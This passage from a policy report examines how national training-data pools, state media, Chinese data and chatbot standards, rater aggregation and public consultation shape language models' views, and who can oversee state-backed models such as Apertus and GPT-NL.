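The same pool can be a negligible share of the training data in one language and a large share in another. The multilingual version of FineWeb has about 636 million pages in Chinese but 166,000 in Uyghur. If 100,000 new documents were added in either language, they would make up less than 0.02 percent of the documents in Chinese, or about 38 percent of those in Uyghur.

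State media are already prominent in several small languages. They supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian, according to Li and colleagues. At least half of these state-media pages come from controlled outlets. In Māori and Scottish Gaelic, state media supply between 6 and 7 percent of the pages, all from independent broadcasters. A broadcaster's archive may be some of the best text available in such a language, and a pool that excluded it could produce a noticeably worse model.

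These shares may be too low, because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. They found that state media supply 0.2 percent of Chinese pages, while Waight and colleagues found 1.64 percent by searching for copied text in a different corpus.

One source can dominate the text on a narrow subject, just as it can in a small language. State-coordinated text was rare in the Chinese corpus as a whole but made up almost a quarter of the documents that mentioned certain political institutions. A ministry that contributed its guidance on pensions or planning permission could likewise supply most of what a model learns about those rules.

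Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in one country. Official documents from a small country often fit this description. In a smaller study of 41 vaccination schedules, they found signs that health authorities affect models in much the same way as state media. This can be useful, because a parent who asks when a child should be vaccinated will usually want the national schedule, and a pool could help a model give it. The same process becomes a problem when the official text is about whether the government has managed its hospitals well.

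### Political leanings in ordinary training data

Training data can have a political leaning even when no government has tried to influence it. Ceron and colleagues took large samples from the English training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, leaving out code and mathematics. They used AI classifiers to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining data, an average of 5.4 percent of documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. The two sets of post-training data for OLMo 3 had less political material, about 2.5 percent, but were more one-sided, with ratios of 6.3 and 4.5 to 1.

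The researchers then compared the views in the data with each model's answers to 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. The statements covered eight issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. Across those issues, the average correlation between the data and the models was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction before and after post-training.

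Ceron and colleagues caution that a correlation does not prove the data caused the models' views. Eight issues is also a very small sample, and the pretraining datasets had almost the same leanings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. A model's answers would therefore match nearly any of these datasets, even ones it had not trained on.

The datasets' developers filtered the web in different ways, but the datasets still had much the same political balance. A national pool of text from outside the web could change that balance more than another filter would.

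### From web text to national pools

The machine readings and scientific data in national pools would not change the balance of political text in a model's training data. If 24 percent of the documents about a party institution repeat official scripts, adding a million hours of factory readings will not change that figure. A pool's share of the text on a particular subject is therefore a much better guide to its influence on a model's values than its total size.

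A pool could also make a model more balanced. Suppose a web corpus has 1,000 documents about a political event, and 240 of them repeat a government's script. If a national archive adds 1,000 articles that don't repeat the script, from newspapers with different politics, the share of documents that do falls from 24 to 12 percent. Digitised newspapers, parliamentary debates and court decisions could help, especially for periods and places that the web covers badly.

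A pool that includes every side can still be lopsided, because some sides publish far more than others. In Li and colleagues' comparison of state media from Russia and Ukraine, state-controlled Russian outlets had 215,984 English articles and Ukrainian ones had 4,066. A developer who gave every article the same weight would take 98 percent of the material from Russia. To give the two countries equal weight, the developer would have to use each Ukrainian article about 53 times as often as each Russian one, and a model might start to memorise the Ukrainian articles.

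Balanced sources do not guarantee accurate answers either. Li and colleagues also had four older models look up relevant articles and answer questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. The models' answers varied less between languages when they could draw on state media from all the countries involved than when each language had only one country's media. But the answers agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. Because the models looked up the articles rather than training on them, the result is only suggestive for training.

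Post-training, where content rules and human raters have the most direct influence, can hide or reverse a slant from pretraining. It removed most of the slant from the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested, but in another experiment Llama 2 still favoured China's government after post-training in English. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the amount of slanted text, its language and when the model saw it. Nobody can therefore predict a finished model's views from the contents of a pool alone, and a neutral answer from the finished model does not show that the pool was balanced.

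A government could measure a pool's effect more directly by training two small models that differ only in whether their training data includes the pool. Both would get the same post-training, and testers would ask them the same political questions in every language the pool covers. The test would cost far less than training a leading model. Repeating it with different mixture weights would show how many times a developer could repeat the pool in training before the answers began to change.

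## Who decides which views and preferences the pool carries?

In China, state bodies make most of these choices, because they write the standards for datasets, labelling and chatbot answers. In democracies, libraries and archives choose much of the text that a national pool could offer. AI companies choose who rates a model's answers and write the rules for its behaviour. Several projects have asked the public how a model should behave, but a company or research team made the final decision.

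### Five choices

The pool's operator first decides which sources to admit. If it covers a long strike at a car factory with statements from the ministry and the company but not the union's newsletter, a model trained on the pool will learn little about why the workers walked out.

The operator also decides what counts as quality. A filter that favours formal prose may then remove the newsletter.

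Labellers then tag the remaining data. One labeller might tag an article about a strike "pay dispute" while another tags it "social unrest", and a model trained on the tags will tend to copy the more common one.

In post-training, raters compare answers to questions such as whether a strike was justified, and training favours the kind of answer most of them prefer. Someone also writes the rules for the model's behaviour, which might require it to present both sides or avoid the subject.

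The ratings and rules are far smaller than the archive and much easier to change. A government that disliked a model's answers about strikes could press for a new rule and see the effect within weeks, but changing the newspapers in the pool would have no effect until a developer trained another model.

### China's "correct" viewpoint

China's August 2025 technical standards include political acceptability in their definition of dataset quality. According to Hoffman, they describe a high-quality dataset as having "large" scale, "robust" security, "correct" viewpoint, "good" results and "wide" application. Evaluators check that a dataset is accurate, complete, timely and consistent, and that it contains no illegal content, which includes discrimination, commercial violations and anything that violates "socialist core values".

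The 12 official socialist core values include prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism. Few people would object to most of them, so the effect of the ban depends on what officials count as a violation. The State Administration for Market Regulation's draft standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), lists violations. They include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many countries restrict, but also harm to "the image of the state", which could cover an accurate report on a badly handled flood.

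State institutes do much of the drafting. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, names six state bodies that compiled the official guidelines on building these datasets. The national data standards committee is preparing eight national standards, including versions of its August documents on format and classification, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC609 Data 2nd Standards Week in 2025*.

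Some Chinese scholars want a broader idea of quality. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *人工智能就绪的公共语料库*, argue that a public body of training text should also be open and legitimate, benefit everyone and let the public help create it. The National Data Administration has accepted part of this, at least in the April draft of its dataset plan, which calls for guarding against bias and considering "the diverse needs of all sectors of society". The draft offers no method for reconciling those needs with a single correct viewpoint.

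### Rules for chatbots

A separate standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), covers chatbots and other generative services open to the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but companies have good reason to follow it because it supports the process of registering a service with the regulator. Under an earlier version, translated in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, companies already had to assess themselves against the requirements and submit the results when they registered.

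A developer must take a random sample from each source before collecting data. If more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use the source at all. Suppose a news website has 10,000 articles and 600 of them break the content rules. The developer cannot use any of them, including the 9,400 that are acceptable. If only 400 broke the rules, the developer could collect the whole site and filter out those 400. A newspaper that often criticises the government could therefore be excluded from the training data, including its articles on unrelated subjects such as sport and cooking.

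Developers must also combine foreign data with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard does not define. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. After filtering, inspectors check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

The finished model must then pass tests of its answers. At least 90 percent of its answers to a sample of 1,000 or more risky questions must be free of prohibited content. The company also needs two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from the first set and at most 5 percent of a sample from the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

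A developer therefore can't simply make the model decline every question about politics. The model has to discuss China's political system without harming the national image, which probably means giving a favourable account. It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. The standard's American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the tougher measures are easy to enforce when Chinese companies are competing so hard.

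These rules could also improve provenance. The 2024 draft on training data requires developers to attach a source to every item and record whether their filters found anything risky in it. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard* reports that the final version took effect on the same day as the chatbot standard. If the final version keeps this requirement, an inspector could use the records to trace a document to its source and see which passages the censorship filters had flagged. The draft provides for inspecting these records but not for publishing them.

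The state also supplies approved text. In 2023 The Decoder reported on an officially approved dataset that was probably too small to train a capable model but could help align one by adjusting its behaviour in post-training. In June 2026 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, reported that its website had launched a platform offering training text from the media. The platform's partners include China Telecom and the AI company iFlytek. The newspaper also has a "mainstream values corpus", which one of its companies is using in an AI product that helps officials write and check documents.

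### The labelling cities

In December 2024 the Chinese government adopted the National Development and Reform Commission's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of the Data Labeling Industry* (2025), which was published the next month. The policy set a target of more than 20 percent annual growth in data labelling by 2027, supported by tax relief, public contracts and local labelling "bases". It also encouraged government departments to work with companies on labelling and training for models that handle government business.

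By the end of September 2025, seven pilot cities had 362 labelling companies and 85,000 workers (Wang, 2025, *我国已建成高质量数据集总量超500PB*). By the end of that year, their work had helped develop 260 models (Gao, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). In July 2026 Xinhua put the workforce at about 140,000, up about 65 percent in less than a year. In August the National Data Administration announced that it would extend the pilots to 32 more cities, making 39 in all (MLex, 2026, *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities*). The new pilots cover manufacturing, healthcare, transport and robots, so many of the workers will probably label medical scans and machine parts rather than political answers.

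Workers who rate answers have limited freedom to express their own views. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), a draft standard, divides the work among labellers, reviewers, arbitrators and supervisors. When labellers disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision. Under the draft, at least 30 percent of the examples used for fine-tuning, a form of post-training, should concern safety. This category includes the core values as well as ordinary dangers. If more than 5 percent of a batch of safety examples breaks the rules, the whole batch is void.

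The draft's examples are harmless. In one, a user asks how to run a red light safely. The preferred answer is that this is illegal and dangerous, and the rejected answer is to avoid the cameras. The same procedure would apply to a question about a banned protest, where the labellers' personal opinions would count for very little. The final standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative AI Data Annotation Security Specification* (2025), has much the same main sections, though details may have changed. Expanding from seven cities to 39 will bring in people from more places, but it will add little variety of opinion if they all have to follow the same political rules.

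### What libraries and archives keep

Legal deposit laws in many democracies require publishers to give the national library a copy of what they publish, regardless of viewpoint, so the library receives pamphlets attacking the government as well as those praising it. National archives have more discretion. They keep only a small part of the paperwork a government produces, and archive staff and government departments decide which part.

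Neither institution chose its collection to represent the population. A farm labourer in the 19th century might appear in an archive only because a magistrate fined him or a parish gave him relief, and in both cases an official wrote the record. Languages that people mostly spoke rather than wrote are missing for the same reason. A developer can give rare documents more weight in training, but can't do this for documents that were never written.

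Copyright narrows the selection further. The Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* describes a dataset of about a million books from Harvard's library, with roughly 248 billion tokens. All the books are out of copyright, so most are old. A model trained heavily on them would learn much more about what educated people thought a century or more ago than about what anyone thinks now.

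European law lets libraries use more works for research than for datasets they supply to companies. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) explains that research organisations and heritage institutions may mine any work they have lawful access to for scientific research. Others, including companies, may mine works only if the rights holders have not opted out. A library could therefore use AI to study its recent novels but might have to leave many of them out of a dataset for commercial developers.

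Norway's government gave the National Library a mandate to work on language models, and Brygfjeld (2025) describes the talks with rights holders that followed. The two sides first had to agree on principles, including the type and age of the content, who could use it and for what, and how to license the models. Formal negotiations over licences and payment began in early 2025. This process gives authors and newspapers a say, but readers and the people in the news stories take no part in it.

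Norwegian researchers have also shown how a measure of quality can favour one kind of writing. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), Javier de la Rosa and colleagues trained models with and without different parts of the library's collection, then ran them on Norwegian tests of skills such as translation, summarising and general knowledge. Newspapers and books as a whole improved the scores, but fiction may have lowered them. An operator who selected text by these scores might drop the novels, although a country's novels probably contain more about how its people live and disagree than its encyclopaedias do.

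In the summer of 2026, the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL) surveyed its members on how libraries create, publish and govern text datasets, and how those datasets relate to commercial and non-commercial models (*Text Datasets and AI Models*, 2026). The survey included bulk downloads and controlled access as well as published collections. CENL also noted that many libraries have seen crawlers slow down their websites, so AI companies may already be taking text without any agreement. *Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries* (Lu, Ridge and colleagues, 2026) presents early results, and CENL plans a white paper. Because CENL asked for one coordinated reply from each library, the survey records the positions of institutions, not those of authors or readers.

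### How pooled ratings lose minorities

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can produce a model that ignores a large minority. Suppose a user asks how to care for an elderly father who can no longer live alone. Answer A recommends a good care home, and answer B recommends that he move in with his family. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B.

Developers usually train a separate program, called a reward model, to turn such comparisons into scores. In the most common method, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores, *r*:

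P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

For this chance to be 70 percent, A's lead must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the chatbot at first gave A and B equally often and β is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off is

P(A) / P(B) = e^((r_A − r_B)/β) = (0.7/0.3)^(1/β).

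With a penalty weight of 1, the chatbot recommends a care home 70 percent of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred that answer. With a weight of 0.1, the ratio of that answer to the other is (0.7/0.3) to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1. The chatbot then recommends a care home more than 99.9 percent of the time and almost never gives the answer that 30 percent of the raters preferred.

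A bigger pool of ratings would not solve this, because a million raters who split 70 to 30 would give A the same lead. The scores also don't show why people disagreed. They would be the same whether everyone slightly favoured care homes or 30 percent of the population rejected them on religious grounds.

Arbitration makes the loss worse. If an arbitrator settled every dispute in favour of A, as the Chinese draft would allow, the training data would show unanimous support for A. The formula would then put no upper limit on A's lead.

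The simplest remedy is to keep the penalty high, so the chatbot's answers vary as much as the raters' preferences do. But the same setting would also apply to questions of fact. If 30 percent of raters liked an answer with the wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug, users would get the wrong dose far too often. Someone has to decide which questions are matters of opinion, and people disagree about that too.

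Another remedy is to record which group each rater belongs to and look for an answer every group can accept. Suppose answer C explains both options and what each would involve. The 70 raters rank A first, C second and B last, while the 30 rank B first, C second and A last. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, A averages 1.4 points, C averages 1 and B averages 0.6. A developer who wants the highest average chooses A, but one who wants the least satisfied group to do as well as possible chooses C, because the 30 raters give A no points and C one point each.

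This protects minorities, but it could also let a very small group block an answer that nearly everyone else prefers. The operator would have to decide which groups count and ask raters about their religion or politics, which many would rather not reveal to a government.

### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* was the best-known early attempt to let the public write a model's rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes through Polis, the tool the choir project later used. The team turned the popular statements into a "constitution" and trained a model to follow it. About half of the constitution's ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own rules. This model showed less social bias than one trained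 on Anthropic's version and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

The researchers left out statements that divided the participants, including one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities. Their method was therefore good at finding common ground but gave the model no guidance on the questions where people disagreed most.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, kept raters' disagreements in the data. It recorded 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, along with details about each person. The models' rankings depended partly on who was rating them and what those people chose to discuss. But the researchers recruited people through an online work platform and most of the conversations were in English, so the samples from most countries were small and unrepresentative.

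By 2025 the samples were larger. A team including researchers from Meta surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. This is a problem for any rating system. If both answers recommend a care home, a rater who wants the father to live with his family cannot choose that view, and no method of counting votes can recover it. The team therefore collected almost 200,000 comparisons between answers that it had deliberately made more varied.

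In 2025, OpenAI also asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers on contested subjects, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some rules and turned down other suggestions, so the public's role was advisory.

In China, researchers have started from official values instead of a survey. *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing tests of a model's values suffer from Western bias. The researchers divided China's 12 official core values into 50 more specific ones and compiled over 250,000 rules from them. When five Chinese annotators judged options in difficult situations, they agreed with the corpus 87.5 percent of the time. The complaint about Western bias is reasonable, but five people can't show what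 a country of 1.4 billion believes, and nobody asked the public whether these were the right 12 values.

A national pool could do better than any of these projects, because a government can draw a random sample and reach people who never use a chatbot. The sample would need to be large. A survey of 1,000 people measures the majority's view to within about three percentage points, but it would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population.

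### The people or the government of the day?

Supporters of national data make the fair complaint that companies answer to their owners and customers, and a small country may have few of either. The companies' raters are often whoever a contractor could hire. A manager at iFlytek told Huanqiu, a Chinese state news site, that models trained mainly on English develop an English way of reasoning and misunderstand Chinese ideas. In traditional medicine, for example, a patient may complain of "internal heat", which makes little sense without the Chinese context. iFlytek sells Chinese-language AI, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but speakers of many smaller languages could make the same complaint with more reason.

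The opposing argument is that the government would choose the operator, pay for the work and supply much of the text. An elected government often has the support of less than half the voters, and it could leave office while a model trained under its rules remained in use. In an authoritarian state, the public cannot remove the government, and Waight and colleagues have found that state control of the media affects models' answers. Stewart, one of that study's researchers, told The New York Times in *China wants to shape what the world's AI knows* that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message". Unlike readers of the People's Daily, chatbot users usually don't know whose views they are reading.

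People can also leave a company more easily than a national pool. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's answers can try another, but switching helps little if every developer in the country has used the same text and ratings.

The case for a national pool is strongest for text that an independent library has collected under legal deposit. Such a collection spans many governments and includes their opponents' work, and no minister chose the books. A government can still influence what enters the pool by deciding which parts to pay to digitise, so the library should make that decision and publish its reasons. The case is much weaker for ratings and rules of behaviour, because a government can change these quickly and no equivalent of legal deposit requires it to include its critics' views.

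A pool could leave these disagreements open. It could publish separate ratings for each group large enough to protect its members' identities, along with the answers raters rejected, and let developers decide how to combine the ratings. For the factory strike, a developer would get both the ministry's statements and the union's newsletter, and would see that people in the factory's town judged the answers differently from people elsewhere. Companies would still make the final choice, but they could choose differently from one another, and outsiders could check whose preferences each had followed.

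## Who can oversee a foundation model that the state helps to build?

Courts and data protection authorities can stop a state-coordinated foundation model, a general-purpose model for which a government supplies or arranges much of the money, data or direction. But they usually learn of these projects late and see little of how the models work. Outside researchers can see far more of some models, especially Switzerland's Apertus, but they can't force anyone to change them. Oversight is weakest when the same government supplies a model's data, funds its development, regulates it and buys it.

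### One government in four roles

Suppose a health ministry gives a developer hospital records, pays for the training, writes the rules for medical AI and buys the model to draft discharge letters. This weakens the check on consent, because if the ministry's regulators find that the developer had no right to use the records, they also find against the colleagues who released them. Officials also have a reason to settle for a warning, since ordering the model's withdrawal would waste the ministry's investment. Once hospitals rely on the model, suspending it would also disrupt their work.

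When a state funds a model and then buys it, the purchase is weaker evidence that the model works. A private customer drops a product that works badly, but the ministry may keep using the model to justify the cost, and then cite its own hospitals' use as evidence of demand. Errors are also harder to find when the buyer supplied the data. If doctors have long under-recorded pain in one group of patients, the model will learn to under-record it too, and will look accurate when tested against the hospitals' records.

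Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, from May 2026, argues that governments are moving from regulating AI companies to being their customers and partners. It reports that British officials describe their work with AI vendors as "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to develop the tools further. The label could matter, since procurement rules usually require open competition and published contracts. Privacy International is a campaign group, and its comparison of public spending on AI to subsidies for oil and tobacco assumes much of the harm it warns about. But its point that the state's roles as regulator, customer and partner overlap doesn't depend on that comparison.

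### Apertus, GPT-NL and the Korean contest

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss national supercomputing centre, and the researchers chose the data themselves. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, mostly from open web collections. An appendix lists Swiss sources that the team might use later but had not used in pretraining, so the model is poor evidence of what national data would do to one. It is still good evidence of how outsiders can oversee a publicly funded model.

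To handle objections, the team checked which websites blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' text from the whole collection, including copies crawled as early as 2013, when the sites still allowed it. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones. The team kept text from sites whose crawler rules it couldn't retrieve. It also left about 2 percent of the tokens out of the training loss, so that the model was never trained to predict every word of a passage, and found that this largely prevented the model from reproducing its training text.

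For controversial subjects, the researchers wrote an 11-article "Swiss AI Charter" and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. On average, 97 percent of those who took a side agreed with each article. This is limited evidence of public support, because few people oppose "preventing harm" or "respectful communication", and the survey question did not show how the charter would change an answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, then scored possible answers against the charter. Outsiders know this because the team published its methods, along with the weights, the training code, intermediate copies of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the data.

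Openness has not made Apertus unbiased. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that it reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. The current version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026 and can process images and sound. According to CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents. The model has passed four million downloads, but weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness, as Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

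GPT-NL, the Dutch model, follows stricter rules on permission. The research organisation TNO is building it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT co-operative of Dutch universities, using €13.5 million of public money. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the published part of the model's training data, which includes only text whose licence allows commercial use and sets no conditions on the resulting model. This rule excluded Wikipedia, so the researchers turned facts from its sister project Wikidata into Dutch sentences. The published part has about 523 billion tokens, 36 billion of them in newly assembled Dutch collections.

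The rest comes from private contributors, chiefly the commercial news publishers, who supplied 25 years of articles that outsiders cannot read. A presentation by GPT-NL (2026) gives the size of the whole pretraining set as about 540 billion tokens, so the private part would be only about 3 percent of the total. If the private part is all in Dutch, it would be roughly a third of the Dutch text. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reported that the team planned to publish metadata about the copyrighted content.

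A publisher can withdraw from GPT-NL, but the team does not retrain the model on demand. It keeps paying the publisher until the next version comes out. Users must request the weights under a licence, so TNO can tell them when someone has withdrawn data. Data providers are also represented through a Content Board, according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*. The people in the news stories are not data providers, so they are not represented there.

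GPT-NL also shows the conflict of roles. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) says the interior ministry is leading the project's progress and testing the model for government use. The ministry paid for three of the first five trials, and TNO and the forensic institute, which are building the model, ran the other two. A model that does well in such trials may still disappoint an outside customer. The national library and DPG Media, a large news publisher, have since begun trials. CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* (2026) says the model has been in beta since February 2026, with a public version expected at the end of the year.

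South Korea runs a contest between companies, and its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reported that plans to release models openly counted in their favour. The state pays for computing, data and engineers. Particle.news' *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* reported that its contribution to data was 10 billion won (about $7 million) of shared datasets, plus 2.8 billion won for a team's own specialised collection. The ministry so influences part of the training data, and each company chooses the rest.

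In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, instead of the expected one, and opened a new competition for a place. Motif Technologies, which had lost in 2025, won the place but was narrowly eliminated in August. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026), benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert evaluation for 35 and user evaluation for 25. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain. Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because the Korean models were far behind the leading ones.

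The Korean government has shown that it will cut off projects it supports. But the first evaluation measured performance, usefulness in the field, cost efficiency and impact (The Asia Business Daily, 2026), and none of these covers how a team obtained its data or dealt with objections. Released weights let outsiders test a model's answers, but they don't show what the team trained it on.

Anyone can inspect Apertus, but if a website owner later objects, there is no way to recall the copies already downloaded. TNO knows who has GPT-NL and can ask them to switch to a new version, but it also decides who gets the weights.

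### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act applies to public bodies as well as companies. A developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy on copyright, and publish the training summary. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token. By that estimate, the larger Apertus model of 2025, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, took 6.3 × 10^24 calculations, about two-thirds of the threshold.

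In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine the developer of a general-purpose model, demand documents, test the model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This helps with the conflict of roles, because the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models rather than the Dutch ministries that support GPT-NL. But the Commission has its own conflict, because it has backed TildeOpen, a language model from the Latvian company Tilde, and pays for many of the data spaces that might supply such models.

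The Act excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. GPT-NL's trials are near this boundary because customers pay for a research programme but run the model on real tasks.

AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are outside the Act too, whoever runs them. If an intelligence service adapted a public model for its own analysts, the Commission could still examine the public version but would have no power over the adapted one. An agency that later used the adapted version for ordinary policing would bring it under the Act.

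In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative service that could influence public opinion. Under the 2023 rules on these services, inspectors can also require the company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how labellers did their work. This is more access than most Western regulators have used so far. But the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, also controls online content. The rules also don't apply to models that an organisation builds and uses without offering them to the public in China, so a police force could use an internal model without registering it.

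China's Data Security Law, by contrast, gives the state access to data. Organisations must cooperate when police or state security bodies want data to protect national security or investigate crime. The law refers to "strict" approval procedures but does not require a court order. Hoffman points out that this duty also covers data exchanges. Their detailed trading records, which help auditors, could also show police which company bought a dataset and what it planned to do with it.

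### Who could step in?

The table compares five possible overseers in a democracy with independent courts.

| Overseer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Can demand documents and data | Strong on personal data, weaker on a model's values | Protected by law, but the state pays for it | Can ban processing |
| Auditor-general | Public bodies' files; companies' only if a law or contract allows | Strong on spending and procedure | High | None |
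| Parliament | Ministers' answers and committee evidence | Few technical staff | Low if the government has a majority | Can cut funding or change the law |
| Court | What the parties disclose or judges order | Depends on expert witnesses | High | Can declare a project unlawful |
| Outside researchers | Whatever the developer publishes | Often the best | High, unless they need the government's money or data | None |

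Data protection authorities have acted fastest. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks while it made changes. Two weeks after the order, European authorities responded by agreeing on a joint task force, a Dutch minister told the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2023). In 2024 the Italian authority also warned that a deal giving OpenAI a publisher's archive might break the law, because newspapers contain a lot of personal data. GPT-NL relies on a similar archive, although TNO says it removes or anonymises personal data before training.

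These authorities can in principle go further. The European Data Protection Board, which brings them together, advised that they may in some cases order a developer to delete a model trained on unlawfully processed data (EDPB, 2025). So far they have been cautious. The Dutch authority's *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) concluded that developers had obtained some sensitive data unlawfully, but that using the resulting models was not inherently unlawful. A ministry that trained a model on records it could not lawfully use might therefore be able to keep it. European data protection law also allows governments to exempt public bodies from fines, which leaves the authorities with orders and publicity.

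Auditors-general are better at checking whether officials followed their own rules than at judging the content of training data. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that public bodies used and found that six failed to meet basic requirements. It could do similar work on GPT-NL, checking what the €13.5 million grant paid for and whether the developers met its conditions. It would probably need outside help to judge whether a training set was politically lopsided.

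Parliaments depend heavily on what ministers know. When Dutch members of parliament asked about ChatGPT in 2023, the minister replied that the government had no information on how the chatbot processed data, and welcomed the data protection authority's questions to OpenAI (Tweede Kamer, 2023). A minister whose department is paying for a model would find it harder to give that answer. Parliaments have more influence when they write laws. Open Future (2024) traces the AI Act's duty to publish a training summary to amendments from the European Parliament.

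Courts have ended at least one government data pool. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020, after the law behind SyRI had been in force for more than five years, a court in The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the judges could not check how it worked, and they gave this as one reason for their ruling. SyRI was not a foundation model, and a judge would find it harder to trace harm back to one person's record in a model trained on millions of records. Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case, has been much more positive about the new Dutch model. Its *GPT-NL* (2026) presents the model as evidence that privacy-friendly AI is possible.

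Outside researchers did not need anyone's permission to find that Chinese state media had influenced commercial models. For a model such as Apertus, they can also check the training data. Their findings change a project only if a newspaper, regulator or customer takes them up.

NHS England, rather than any of these bodies, paused Foresight, the British model trained on pandemic health records. It did so because a committee of doctors that it had promised to consult objected. A right to be consulted before training may therefore protect people better than a stronger regulator afterwards, if the government keeps its promise to consult.

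### A lever for the public or for the state?

Pooling gives the public some power over developers because a government can attach conditions to access. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes that developers above a certain size disclose their training data to an independent evaluator, and that data vendors check who is asking for certain datasets and report this to the government. *National AI Ambitions Need a Data Governance Backbone. RDaF Can Provide It* (Campo and Marcum, 2025) suggests that American agencies require records of data provenance and use as a condition of funding, which would need no new law.

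Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that data are difficult to control. They are easy to copy and hide, and one developer's use doesn't reduce the supply for others. Like a data trust, a government has the most leverage over data that crawlers cannot reach. If developers can train on hospital records only inside a secure environment, its operator can refuse them access, inspect the training run and withhold the model until they meet the conditions.

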